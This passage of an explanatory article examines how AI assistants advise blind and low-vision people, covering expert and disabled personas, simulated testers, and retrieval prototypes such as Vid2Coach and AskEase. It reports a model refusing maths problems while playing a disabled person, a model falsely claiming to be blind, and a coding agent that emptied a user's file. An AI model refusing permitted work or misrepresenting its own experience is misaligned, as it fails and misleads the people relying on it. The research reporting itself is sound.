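When people wanted guidance, for example on whether to worry about chest pain, the role raised the average by 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice. When they wanted an explanation, it lowered the average by 0.12. Answers with a role also tended to be longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, all of which a screen reader user has to listen to.

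Other tests gave conflicting results on accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of the expert persona lowered scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, though long versions improved results on five of eight kinds of open-ended task. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference.

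The small, patchy gains are unsurprising. The word "therapist" may make a model more likely to mention non-visual techniques it has already learned, but it can't supply any that were missing from its training. A professional manner is much easier to produce because it appears in nearly everything professionals write, but very little of that writing explains how butter sounds as it cooks. The cook might still be told to watch the colour, after a warm introduction and a reminder about hot pans.

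### The blind adviser

When a model plays a disabled person, it may also act out stereotypes about disability. The best-known evidence comes from *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), which tested 19 personas on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law, medicine and programming. None of the personas was blind, but one was "a physically-disabled person". Playing that person, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average than it did as "an able-bodied person". This is a relative fall, such as from 60% correct to 40%. The gap was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 sets.

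None of the questions required physical ability, and when the researchers asked directly, the model answered that disability had nothing to do with skill at maths. Yet when given the persona of a disabled person, it often refused to do maths because of the disability. Refusals made up 58% of its errors with that persona. The prompt may have encouraged them, since one version included the instruction to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which comes close to asking the model to guess what a disabled person can't do.

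Telling the model not to refuse, or not to rely on stereotypes, made little difference. Giving the persona a relevant skill, such as "a physically disabled historian" for questions about history, helped much more. By the same logic, "an experienced blind cook" might be a safer persona than "a blind person", but this is a guess.

Those models are long out of date. Even then, GPT-4-Turbo showed bias against fewer of the personas (42%) than the June 2023 ChatGPT-3.5 did (80%). Nobody seems to have repeated the disability comparison on 2026 models, so the 33% may not apply to them. In 2025, though, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details in a persona could still lower a model's score by almost 30 percentage points, and their remedies worked only on the largest models.

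Stereotypes can be flattering too. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write social media posts as people with various disabilities, including "a person with blindness". They compared the results with about 1,250 real Reddit posts by disabled people, 165 of them from a forum about blindness. VADER, the word-list program used in AccessEval, rated at least 96% of each model's posts positive and 53% of the real posts negative.

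People often post on such forums because something has gone wrong, and 204 of the real posts came from a forum about depression. But even if all 204 were negative, about 44% of the other real posts must have been negative too. The models used words like "grateful", "journey", "smell" and "aroma" more often than the real posters, who wrote more about pain, doctors and jobs. So a model can easily use the vocabulary of the other senses, but mentioning smells doesn't explain how to do a task without sight, such as telling when eggs are done.

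The same kind of prompt can produce bleak stereotypes in a different task. Bombieri and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 filled in questionnaires as disabled people. The simulated people had less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life.

A model may claim to be blind even without being given a persona. In *An LLM 'preteneded' to be blind, am I bothered?* (2024), a discussion on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision users of Apple products, an unregistered user shared a model's comment on an article about image descriptions. The comment included the words "As someone who is blind myself". The post doesn't show the prompt, so the model may have been given a persona.

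Seven people replied, too few to show what blind people in general think. One found it funny. Another wasn't offended, but thought an AI shouldn't claim to be blind or sighted unless asked to role-play. A member of the site's editorial team wasn't personally bothered either, but wanted developers to be cautious about making models seem human.

A false claim of blindness probably matters more in practical advice than in a comment on an article. When a blind cook says she waits for the sizzling to die down, her experience is evidence that the method works. A model that writes the same sentence has no experience of cooking, and the person listening can't tell whether the method came from a real cook.

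### The simulated tester

Simulating blind testers could save the time and money it takes to recruit them. In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how closely GPT-4o could imitate 40 people with low vision. The participants answered multiple-choice questions about up to 25 pictures, such as what colour someone's hair was. They got 60% right on average, but individual scores ranged from 0% to 99%, so no single persona could represent them all.

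When GPT-4o was given a description of a participant's sight, its answers matched that person's 59% of the time, the same as when it answered as a fully sighted assistant. In some replies it wrote that it couldn't make out details and then described them anyway, including plates on a table and a background that might be tiles. Agreement rose to 70% when the prompt also included one example of how the participant had described a picture and answered questions about it. When it answered as a totally blind person, the model said "I can't tell" every time, but the researchers hadn't given it the pictures, so it had little basis for any other answer.

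Newer models have the same difficulty. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol personas based on 56 real people with low vision. Each persona included the person's eye-chart result, sensitivity to contrast and diagnosis. The model then had to copy out sentences in smaller and smaller print, as that person would. (The images were always legible, and the prompt gave the supposed print size.)

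The models mostly stopped near the size in the eye-chart result. But some people read worse than that result suggests. Someone with macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, may recognise single letters but be unable to read a sentence of the same size. The models didn't allow for this, although a simple statistical formula using the same three facts could partly predict who would read worse. No model was more accurate than assuming that everyone's reading limit equals their eye-chart result, and that assumption was wrong by an average of one and a half lines on the chart.

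In another experiment, Chen gave 14 models clear photographs along with a persona with blurred vision. At the strongest blur, the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects, while four sighted people who saw photographs with the equivalent blur did no better than chance. Blurring the photographs themselves lowered every model's score, so the task could reveal an effect of blur, but describing the blur in the persona did not produce one.

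The three newest models did much better when Chen asked them to estimate how accurately people with each level of sight would name the objects. Their estimates captured between 80% and 98% of the real loss of accuracy. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) reports a similar gap for colour blindness, which models could explain but not imitate.

This suggests that a developer could check a recipe more simply by asking the model which steps need sight, without asking it to pretend to be blind. The model would probably flag an instruction like "cook until golden brown". But some of the estimates in Chen's other experiments were badly wrong, and only data from people showed which ones, so blind cooks would still have to try the recipe.

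Role-play is even less convincing when the test involves using a computer. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) compared eight blind and low-vision people with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both attempted the same 60 everyday tasks in Windows, such as making a chart in Excel. In one version, the agent could use only the keyboard and was prompted to assist a blind user. It completed 42% of the tasks, while the people completed about 85% in a third of the time.

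Newer agents would probably complete more of the tasks, but they might still not work the way a blind person does. The agent often typed long commands where participants moved through folders and menus. When something went wrong, participants usually repaired the last step, but the agent tended to start again. Participants listened for a confirmation such as "Saved", while the agent often stopped before pressing Save. The agent could also always see the whole screen. A button with no label can stop a screen reader user completely, but an agent that sees the button's icon may not register a problem.

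*ScreenAudit* (2025) describes a way round this. The system operates an app through a real screen reader and gives the model the screen reader's announcements, so the model can look for faults in what a blind user would hear. People can do something similar by hand. Ashleigh, one of alphagov's *accessibility personas*, is a severely sight-impaired screen reader user invented for testing UK government websites. Her profile sets up a tester's device with a simulation of her sight and the software she uses. According to the instructions, though, this doesn't replace testing with disabled people.

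## How is advice grounded in sources made by and for blind people?

Asking a model to act as a vision rehabilitation therapist doesn't give it a therapist's knowledge. Before building Vid2Coach, Huh and colleagues watched what therapists do with a recipe. They then used a collection of videos and guides to try to supply part of that knowledge.

### What therapists add to a recipe

The three therapists in the study had between four and 18 years' teaching experience. One was an occupational therapist by title and another a teacher of blind and low-vision students, but all three regularly taught cooking. Each received a cooking video and its transcript and rewrote the instructions. The recipes were chocolate chip cookies, a fruit pavlova and eggs Benedict. In a second session, each therapist guided a totally blind cook through the recipe by video call, watching through the cook's smart glasses.

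On average, the therapists made eight changes per recipe to describe what the video showed. Cooks in videos say things like "I will pour this over here", so the therapists named the ingredient and the container. Where the narration mentioned a pan, one therapist specified a medium-sized stainless one. Another noticed that the chef had measured the brown sugar loosely. The narration gave only "one cup", and a cup of packed sugar holds noticeably more. The therapists also added actions the chef had performed without mentioning them.

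A careful sighted viewer could have made most of those eight changes. The other 15 edits were tips and workarounds, which took more specialised knowledge. For example, one therapist suggested putting tactile stickers on the mixer's speed control so that the student could set it alone next time. Both averages come from three people working on three different recipes, and the numbers varied a lot between them.

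During the video calls, the therapists also adapted the instructions to each student, asking what they could see, how much they had cooked and which tools they owned. One therapist asked her student whether he had ever separated an egg before deciding how much to explain. Another learned that her student had a talking scale, so she looked up the weight of a cup of butter and told the student to weigh the butter instead. The direction for medium heat was to turn the dial to five o'clock.

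Even these experts didn't know every technique. One pointed out that therapists also teach navigation, transport and technology, so they often have to search online before they teach a new recipe. They had no central collection to search, so they had to piece the advice together from several places. Vid2Coach automates roughly this search.

### The recipe and the technique

Vid2Coach takes the recipe from an ordinary YouTube video. Software transcribes the narration, and GPT-4o removes greetings and sign-offs and splits the rest into single actions. The system then selects the frames that match each action, and a model describes them by answering fixed questions, such as which tools the cook is using and how. These steps carry out the therapists' eight descriptive changes.

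Starting from ordinary videos gives blind cooks the same choice of dishes as everyone else. One blind cook in the therapist study disliked resources aimed at blind people because she found them "limited in variety" and focused more on simplifying the steps than on the quality of the food. With Vid2Coach, she could follow a television chef's video for eggs Benedict and still learn a blind cook's method for separating the eggs.

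The techniques come from a collection that Huh and colleagues built by searching for words such as "blind" and "low vision" along with words such as "kitchen". It contains 100 cooking videos and 100 other public resources, including blog posts, community guides and instructional articles. A smaller collection for arts and crafts has 30 videos and 50 other resources. Blind and low-vision people made all the videos, but sighted teachers or organisations may have written some of the articles. This could matter because a blind cook explaining her own method is likely to mention what she feels with her fingers, since she relies on it.

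### How the search works

Software first splits the collection's text into short passages called chunks. The model Gemini 1.5 Pro describes the images in words so that the system can search them too. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks with similar meanings get similar lists. These steps happen once, before anyone starts cooking.

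When the user reaches a step, the system writes a query that names the current action and asks for "useful tips and workarounds". The query also includes the user's level of vision, cooking experience, tools and kitchen setup. The embedding model turns the query into numbers as well, and the software compares them with the numbers for every stored chunk, using a measure called cosine similarity:

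cosine similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here *q* is the list of numbers for the query and *d* is the list for a chunk. To get *q* · *d*, the software multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds the results. The length of a list, |*q*| or |*d*|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the proportions within each list, so doubling every number in a list wouldn't change the score. Two lists with the same proportions score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0.

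Real embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody has labelled what each one means. In this invented example, each embedding has just three numbers, which stand for how much a passage concerns eggs, separating one thing from another, and working by touch. A blind cook is about to separate three eggs, and the query gets the numbers (2, 2, 1).

| Invented passage in the collection | Numbers | Similarity to the query |
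|---|---|---|
| Crack the egg into a bowl and lift out the yolk with your fingers, letting the white slip through | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| Drain pasta in a pan with a locking lid | (0, 2, 1) | 0.75 |
| Crack each egg into a separate bowl and feel for bits of shell | (2, 0, 2) | 0.71 |
| Put braille labels on your spice jars | (0, 0, 2) | 0.33 |

For the yolk passage, the top of the fraction is 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. Both lists have a length of 3, so the similarity is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.

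Vid2Coach passes the three best chunks to a language model, which writes the tip. The system always takes the top three, however weak they are, so in the example the model also receives the advice about pasta and has to identify it as irrelevant. The model is instructed to reply "I don't know" if the chunks contain nothing relevant. If they contain several good methods, it can offer the cook a choice.

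The yolk technique comes from a scenario that Huh and colleagues wrote to illustrate the system. Ash, an imaginary blind student, is following a video in which the chef tips the yolk back and forth between two half-shells. He doesn't feel confident doing that and asks for an easier way. Vid2Coach suggests lifting the yolk out by hand, as a blind cook does in one of the collected videos.

An ordinary recipe would probably describe the half-shell method. In the invented example, such a passage might have the numbers (2, 2, 0), because it is about eggs and separating but never mentions touch. Its similarity to the query would be 0.94, so it would rank above the blind cook's technique. Cosine similarity measures whether two passages are about the same thing and doesn't account for whether a blind person could follow the advice. Vid2Coach deals with this mainly by keeping ordinary recipes out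 of the collection, so the choice of the 200 sources probably matters at least as much as the formula. An assistant that searched the whole web in the same way would find far more passages about separating eggs with half-shells than with fingers.

Adding the user's details to the query should help retrieve passages about touch, since the words "totally blind" presumably bring the query closer to them. The details could also make retrieval worse. For example, if the profile mentions a talking thermometer, passages about temperature may score higher even when the cook is asking about eggs.

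### Answers that don't use the collection

Vid2Coach sorts what the user says into five types and searches the collection only when the user asks for tips or workarounds, such as "What's an easier way to do this?" If a cook asks how to use a zester, a fast general-purpose model answers with only the recipe for context. That person might need a blind cook's technique, but they may have to ask for an easier way to use the zester before Vid2Coach searches for one.

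Messages about the cook's progress don't come from the collection either. A model uses the original video to list the signs that a step is finished, and another model looks for those signs through the camera in the user's smart glasses. One sample message reads, "You seem to be complete because the butter looks golden brown." The wording is nearly the same as in the faulty butter reply, but here the system checks the color for the cook. The list can also include non-visual signs, such as bacon that feels crisp under a fork. A model supplies these while processing the video, so they aren't backed by a blind cook's experience.

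Eight blind and low-vision cooks made fewer mistakes with Vid2Coach than with their usual tools, but they had the camera and the rewritten steps as well as the retrieved tips.

### Software manuals and what the user hears

The same method can search very different sources. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes AskEase, an assistant for computer tasks that works inside the NVDA screen reader on Windows. AskEase searches official documentation for 14 applications, which the researchers gathered by hand. They chose pages written for screen reader users when they could find them and otherwise used general help pages.

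AskEase splits the documentation at its subheadings and labels each chunk with the program name and section title. Without these labels, a passage about inserting a column could be from either Word or Excel.

People often don't know the official name for what they want. Someone might ask how to stop the top row disappearing when they scroll, for instance, when Excel's name for the feature is "freeze panes". To allow for this, GPT-5-mini writes five paraphrases of every chunk in each language the system supports, such as English and Chinese. AskEase compares the question with the original and all the paraphrases, and the chunk gets the best of these scores:

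score of a chunk = the largest of *q* · *v*₁, *q* · *v*₂, and so on

Each *v* is the embedding of one version of the chunk. The formula has no division because this embedding model produces vectors of length 1, so *q* · *v* equals the cosine similarity. If the official wording scored 0.52 and the best paraphrase scored 0.81, the chunk's score would be 0.81.

Users willing to wait longer can turn on a further step, in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the software searches with both the draft and the question. The draft may be wrong, but it will likely sound more like a manual than the question does and therefore match the right page.

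Along with the manual, AskEase sends the model a screenshot with a red border round the item the screen reader is on, that item's label, type and keyboard shortcuts, and the program's name and version. Users therefore don't have to describe their setup. Having to do so was a common complaint among the people interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise*. A question takes about ten seconds to answer and costs about half a US cent with GPT-5, the model Chen and colleagues used.

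AskEase's standing instructions contain four rules for answering screen reader users:

- Put keyboard actions first.
- Identify items by the name and type that the screen reader announces, and avoid purely visual descriptions.
- Keep answers short and easy to read.
- Use standard terms.

The instruction "Click the green button" breaks at least the first two rules. Chen and colleagues drew the rules from earlier research on how screen reader users write tutorials and help one another in forums. So in AskEase, blind people's experience mostly shapes the form of the answers, while software companies supply most of the facts. The model is also instructed to admit uncertainty instead of guessing, and to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

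A scenario about Microsoft Word shows why the manual isn't always enough. Nancy, an imaginary blind student, wants page numbers at the bottom left of her essay. AskEase gives her numbered steps, and she uses a keyboard shortcut to hear them one at a time without leaving her document. When she reaches the list of page number styles, her screen reader announces only "page number 1", "page number 2" and "page number 3", so she can't tell which one is on the left.

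Nancy presses another shortcut to say that she is stuck. This time AskEase gives the model a log of her keystrokes and NVDA's speech, the step she was on, and a new screenshot. The model uses the screenshot to identify the style on the left and tells her which spoken name to choose. AskEase doesn't search the documentation for this second answer. A manual describes what the designers meant a menu to contain, but Nancy's difficulty was that her screen reader announced something less informative.

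In a trial with 12 blind screen reader users, participants completed more unfamiliar tasks with AskEase than with their usual tools.

### When to use a manual and when to use experience

The software maker's documentation is usually a better source for keystrokes than a blind user's forum post. The maker knows the correct keystroke for each version of Word, and somebody is responsible for updating the page. A forum post from five years ago may describe a menu that has since moved.

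People learn to brown butter without sight by doing it or from someone else who has, since no company writes a manual for it. They also learn things a manufacturer wouldn't think to write down, such as where to put a sticker on a mixer. Even with software, experience fills gaps in the documentation. Another NVDA user who had struggled with Word's page numbers could have told Nancy what "page number 1" meant.

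But advice from experience also depends on the adviser's circumstances. A cook with some light perception may use it without mentioning it, and a method that works on her electric hob may be a bad idea over a gas flame. Vid2Coach includes the user's level of vision in the query, but this can match them with a similar cook only if the retrieved passage also states that cook's level of vision. AskEase keeps the name of the program with every chunk of documentation. A collection of blind people's techniques could similarly store each author's level of vision and equipment with their advice, if the author chose to share those details.

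### Assistants already in public use

Vid2Coach is a research prototype that sends video from the user's glasses to a laboratory computer. The assistants that blind people can use at home draw mostly on product documentation or information from charities.

Freedom Scientific, which makes the JAWS screen reader, launched an assistant called FS Companion with the 2025 version of JAWS. According to the company's help page, *FSCompanion* (Freedom Scientific, 2024), the assistant is trained on JAWS help and training material and on Microsoft's support content. The page also describes it as searching help resources within seconds of a question, so it may use retrieval, further training or both. It covers JAWS, Windows, web browsing and the main Office programs, and its answers emphasise specific keystrokes. One sample question is how to turn off the Preview Pane in Outlook. JAWS reads the answer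 aloud as soon as it appears, and the cursor stays in the question box for a follow-up.

Because FS Companion is for JAWS users, they don't have to say that they use a screen reader. Its scope has also grown. The University of Missouri System's *JAWS FSCompanion Help Feature* lists help with pairing a braille display and with ZoomText, Freedom Scientific's magnifier for people with low vision. By June 2026, the company was running a training session, *Use AI Features in JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion* (2026), on getting this kind of help from "Vispero Companion", apparently the same assistant under the parent company's name. An extension summarises web pages, according to a May update from Freedom Scientific.

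Ask Microsoft Accessibility is a chatbot for people with any disability. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI FAQ*, it searches the company's accessibility website, online documentation and user forums, among other sources. The forums could add disabled users' experience, though posts can be wrong. The chatbot links to more detailed resources, so users can check its answers. To test it, Microsoft had people try to provoke bad answers. The company reports that it performed well but gives no figures.

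An assistant can be made for blind people and still use sources that don't suit them. Be My Eyes (2025) sells companies a virtual agent called Service AI, which learns about a company's products and answers customers through the Be My Eyes app. The app has more than 900,000 blind and low-vision users, and the agent can transfer a user to a person if the company offers that. If the company's material is full of diagrams and lettered parts, as the manuals were in the study by Padma Reddy and colleagues, the agent may have little non-visual detail to use.

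The Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity, first gave its assistant, ChatRNIB, to staff. Forman's *Transforming service delivery at RNIB with AI chat technology* describes how it helps helpline workers find answers in the charity's knowledge base while a caller is on the line. RNIB wanted a tool that wouldn't make things up when it was uncertain. A worker can also notice when an answer doesn't suit the caller and ask what the caller can see. Forman reports quicker access to information and fewer transfers between teams, but gives no figures, and hopes customers will eventually be able to find information themselves in similar ways.

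RNIB has also put some of its material into Amazon's Alexa, a general-purpose assistant. People can ask it about sight conditions, their rights and the support available. This reaches people who have never heard of a specialist chatbot, including those who have recently begun to lose their sight. It might not help with the butter, because the topics are mostly about sight loss itself rather than how to do things.

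The public assistant that comes closest to answering the butter question belongs to Henshaws, another British sight loss charity. Its website has a chatbot that offers cooking tips, explains the different types of cane and answers questions about the charity's services. When it can't help, it directs people to a contact form. Henshaws doesn't say what the chatbot's sources are, so it's unclear whether the cooking tips come from blind people.

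The charity tried several chatbot products and chose the one that worked best with screen readers. Even so, in its user guide (dated December 2024 in Henshaws' *Latest News*), it warns that JAWS may read out the button that opens the chat as a piece of code. To find the chatbot's replies, JAWS users have to jump to a graphic labelled "agent profile image" and read down from there.

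## Does grounding make the advice better?

The best evidence about grounding comes from trials of the two research prototypes, Vid2Coach and AskEase. Participants did much better with either one than with their usual tools. But both systems do several things besides looking up sources, and neither trial measured the effect of the sources separately.

### Eight cooks in their own kitchens

To test Vid2Coach, Huh and colleagues recruited eight people who already cooked. Six were totally blind, one could perceive some light and shadow, and one had low vision. Their cooking experience ranged from a year or two to 30 years. Two researchers brought ingredients to each person's home, where the participant cooked one recipe with Vid2Coach and another with their usual aids. The researchers chose eggs Benedict and bread flapjacks, a kind of pancake, so that nobody could rely on already knowing the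 dish. They varied the order of the two methods and which recipe went with each.

For the recipe without Vid2Coach, participants had the original video, a transcript and any apps or services they liked. Most used a smart speaker such as Amazon's Alexa, and four used apps that connect blind people to a sighted person, such as Be My Eyes or Aira, which has trained agents. The researchers then counted unintentional errors in the recordings, such as a missed step, a wrong measurement or a misused tool.

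| | With Vid2Coach | With usual aids |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the recipe | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Average number of errors | 4.38 | 11.00 |
| Helpfulness of the instructions (out of 7) | 5.25 | 2.75 |
| Ease of moving around the instructions (out of 7) | 6.25 | 3.25 |
| Mental demand (out of 7, lower is better) | 3.38 | 5.75 |
| Effort (out of 7, lower is better) | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| Frustration (out of 7, lower is better) | 3.88 | 6.00 |
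| Physical demand (out of 7, lower is better) | 4.38 | 6.00 |

Huh and colleagues report 58.5% fewer errors with Vid2Coach. Their averages give a drop of about 60%, perhaps because they calculated a percentage for each cook and then averaged the percentages. The drop is large either way and was statistically significant.

The completion figures are weaker evidence than they look. Everyone cooked with both methods, so only people who finished with one method and not the other can show a difference. In the case most favorable to Vid2Coach, four people finished only with it and nobody finished only with their usual aids. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so chance could plausibly produce this gap.

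The evidence for some of the differences in ratings is also weak. Huh and colleagues count the differences in effort and frustration as significant, but their test statistics support this only if the test looks for a change in one direction. On the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce differences that large about 9% of the time. The difference in physical demand wasn't significant on either test.

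There was also no significant difference in how participants rated the feedback on their progress, which is surprising because Vid2Coach monitors the pan. The two averages seem to be 4.75 and 5.25 out of 7, and it isn't clear which was Vid2Coach's. Sighted helpers may have given good feedback when participants could reach them. Three participants tried to call Aira and couldn't get through. A fourth reached an agent who had to phone his mother because he didn't know how to poach an egg.

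Participants noticed when the advice suited them. One totally blind woman, separating eggs for the first time, liked the tip for checking whether all the white had dripped off the yolk. "They are not asking me to see it but feel it," she said. The butter reply doesn't offer a check that works without sight.

### What produced the improvement?

Besides giving tips from blind people's videos and guides, Vid2Coach described what the chef was doing, read out one action at a time when asked, and used the camera in the user's glasses to give feedback. Huh and colleagues didn't test a version without the tips, so their results can't show what the tips contributed.

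Some of the errors that people made with their usual aids suggest that other parts of the system mattered a good deal.

| Error with usual aids | Part of Vid2Coach that could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Two people didn't slice the bread and another forgot to halve a muffin, although the video mentioned these steps | Reading out one action at a time |
| One person chose a pan too small for the bacon | The description of the chef's pan |
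| Two people used too little oil and burned their pancakes | The description of the cooking, or the camera |
| One person didn't know what poaching meant and broke an egg into the hollandaise sauce | A clear answer to a question (Alexa had told her to cook the egg in simmering water "by poaching") |

A blind cook's technique might have helped with some of these errors, for example by giving a way to judge the oil by touch. But a careful description of an ordinary video would probably have been enough for most of them. Huh and colleagues chose to describe only these errors, but the average implies 88 in total, and a retrieved tip might have prevented a larger share of the others.

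The camera caused errors as well as preventing them. Vid2Coach misjudged one person's pancakes because the camera showed only the top, while the underside was already brown. When some slices of bacon were done and others were raw, it said to keep cooking, and the finished slices burned. It also misheard "It's fun" as "It's done" and moved on to the next step. The overall result includes both the camera's benefits and these errors, so the tips may have helped more than that result suggests, or hardly at all.

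Even the tip about feeling for egg white may not have come from a blind cook. It could easily be one of the non-visual signs that a model writes without using the collection.

The prompt that Huh and colleagues publish for generating the tips raises a further difficulty. Along with the retrieved passages, it contains the user's details and a request for tips and workarounds, so the model also receives a disclosure and something close to an accessibility instruction. It might have written an equally good tip from those alone. A simple ablation could test this by deleting only the passages and having people cook with the tips from each version of the prompt.

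Huh and colleagues chose retrieval because they found prompting models for accessible tips inadequate. This finding fits what blind users describe in interviews, but Huh and colleagues support it only with examples. They don't report which models they prompted, what they asked, or how many answers were faulty.

The Vid2Coach paper also reports technical tests of two other parts of the system. On ten cooking videos, Vid2Coach's descriptions added an average of 11.6 useful facts that the narration had left out, while three general-purpose models added between 3.8 and 6.6. The second test measured how well a model could judge from the camera whether a step was finished. It was right for about 78% of 90 video frames when given a list of visual signs to look for, compared with 40% when given only the instruction. This was a proper ablation of the camera feedback, but nobody scored the tips.

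Outside cooking, the evidence comes from one person, the participant with low vision, who later used Vid2Coach to arrange flowers and build a gingerbread house, with tips from the smaller arts and crafts collection. When she held up part of a side wall and asked whether it was for the roof, Vid2Coach wrongly told her it was. She didn't do either task without the system, so her results have no baseline.

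### Twelve people using Word and Excel

Chen and colleagues tested AskEase with 12 blind screen reader users aged 21 to 44. All had used Word or Excel, but most didn't know the programs well. Each person worked in one of the two programs, attempting two unfamiliar tasks with AskEase and two comparable ones with their usual tools. One task was to count the people of each gender in a table and put the totals in a new table. A task counted only if the person completed it correctly within the 20 minutes allowed for each pair.

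Participants completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and 6 of 24 without it, a highly significant difference. Nine people did better with AskEase, two did equally well and one did worse. Participants also rated physical demand, effort and frustration between 1.25 and 1.58 points lower with AskEase on a seven-point scale. Chen and colleagues don't list mental demand or time pressure among the significant differences.

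The person who did worse with AskEase was a programmer, who completed one task with it. For the tasks without AskEase, he told a coding agent what he wanted, and it finished both in under eight minutes without his opening Excel. At one point the agent emptied his file, and he had to make a copy before he could go on. For some jobs, an agent that does the task may be an alternative to better instructions, at least for someone who knows how to check its work.

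Most of the others used chat assistants such as Gemini for the comparison tasks, and three searched for tutorials. Only two participants mentioned that they used a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions. AskEase always has this information, so the trial largely compared an assistant that had it with assistants that didn't. One woman also didn't say which program she was using and got instructions for three or four different ones. AskEase detects the program automatically.

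This was a fair test of whether AskEase helps people as they normally work, but a poor test of grounding, because a sentence or two from the user might have closed part of the gap. Such a sentence doesn't always work, as the Excel user who was told to click a green button found. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often it would have worked here.

The researchers also didn't test AskEase without its documentation. The screenshot and the rules for answering screen reader users may have helped too, and several participants praised the shortcut for hearing one step at a time. Being able to find her place easily might help a participant more than better instructions would.

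A separate test gives some indication of how much the documentation mattered. Two of the researchers, both beginners with the NVDA screen reader, turned off the display and followed AskEase's instructions for 45 tasks in 12 programs. The first answer, which can draw on the documentation, was enough for 18 tasks. They completed another 25 by using the shortcut for reporting that they were stuck, up to three times per task. In total, they completed 43 of the 45 tasks, or 95.6%, although Chen and colleagues give the figure as 96.6%.

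The help for someone who is stuck doesn't involve a new search. So in most of the completed tasks, the first answer wasn't enough, and the person succeeded because the later help used information about where they had got stuck. The documentation may still have helped, because passages from the first search could have remained in the conversation, and the first answers might have been worse without them. The two researchers also presumably knew roughly what these programs look like, which a person blind from birth would not.

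### Tests with and without added information

No published study seems to have had blind or otherwise disabled people use the same advice assistant with and without retrieval. The closest is the small experiment in which Panda and colleagues added a list of assistive technologies to two models' prompts. The table gives the judge's marks out of 10, averaged over the 12 comparisons for each disability.

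| Disability in the question | Average mark without the list | Average change with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 7.95 | −0.04 |
| Hearing | 7.72 | +0.05 |
| Speech | 7.46 | +0.18 |

This is a null result for vision. The marks rose most for speech, where they had been lowest, and retrieval might likewise help most where a model has the least information. If so, the value of retrieval for the butter question depends on whether the model can already describe how browning butter sounds and smells.

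The experiment can't settle that, because it didn't involve retrieval. The models got the same list with every question, relevant or not, and the list named equipment without explaining any techniques.

Researchers in other fields have tested models with and without retrieval, and the results are mixed. In *Tell Me* (2025), ten working adults tried an emotional wellbeing assistant with and without retrieval. They rated the version with retrieval higher overall (3.8 out of 5 against 3.6), and the biggest difference was in clarity (4.2 against 3.5). But they rated the version without retrieval slightly higher for being well grounded (4.0 against 3.8). These gaps mean little with only ten people, though the last one suggests that users can't always tell whether an answer is based on a source.

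Retrieval can also make answers worse. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, adding passages from clinical guidelines slightly lowered two models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and recall. Sometimes the passages didn't contain the answer. When the researchers excluded questions where a model's response noted this, retrieval improved the smaller model's answers to complex questions but still worsened its answers to simple ones. Users can't exclude those questions in advance, so the full results better reflect what they would experience. Nobody has checked whether the same thing happens with non-visual techniques. If it does, retrieval could worsen answers to fairly simple questions such as "How do I know when the butter is brown?"

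Blind people's needs can shape an assistant without any retrieval. Zhao and colleagues built theirs on three written principles (give guidance continuously, keep it short and admit uncertainty), a step-by-step procedure for the model and a few worked examples. They limited each reply to 128 tokens, or somewhat under 100 words. When they removed each principle in turn, performance dropped every time. Vid2Coach and AskEase lack this kind of test, though Zhao and colleagues' test covered live help with finding things, not how-to advice.

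Developers can also train a model on better answers. In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with EgoBlind, a collection of first-person videos and questions from blind and low-vision people. They used AI models to rewrite many of the reference answers to fit what earlier research had found blind and low-vision people want, such as directions relative to the user and enough detail to act on without padding. Four people checked the new answers against the videos.

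Three open models trained this way gave more accurate answers than matched versions based on the original data, by 4.1%, 4.3% and 0.8%. Their answers were also up to 50.8% shorter. But besides changing the reference answers, Li and colleagues added a second stage of training and gave the model different instructions depending on the first word of the question. The questions are also about what the camera shows, such as where a mug is. The approach could still work for advice, with the practical advantage that the assistant wouldn't need to search a collection each time someone asked a question.

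### The missing experiment

Researchers need to test one model on the same set of tasks, changing one thing in the prompt at a time, to find out whether disability-aware sources improve its advice. They could write six versions of the butter question.

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | "How can I tell when butter has browned?" |
| Disclosure | The plain prompt, plus "I'm totally blind and I own a talking thermometer" |
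| Accessibility instruction | The disclosure, plus a request for steps that don't need sight |
| Persona | The disclosure, plus "You are a vision rehabilitation therapist" |
| Ordinary retrieval | The disclosure and the accessibility instruction, plus three passages from general cookery guides |
| Disability-aware retrieval | The disclosure and the accessibility instruction, plus three passages of similar length by blind cooks |

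Both kinds of retrieval include the disclosure and the accessibility instruction, to test whether sources add anything for a user who has already asked well. Comparing disability-aware retrieval with the accessibility instruction alone would directly test the claim that prompting isn't enough. If the two did equally well, the model probably already knew the techniques, and developers wouldn't need to build a collection.

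The comparison includes ordinary retrieval because any relevant passage might help, whoever wrote it. If general guides worked as well as guides by blind cooks, the benefit would come from the extra detail about the task. General guides could also make the advice worse, since a passage that describes butter by its colour may lead the model to do the same.

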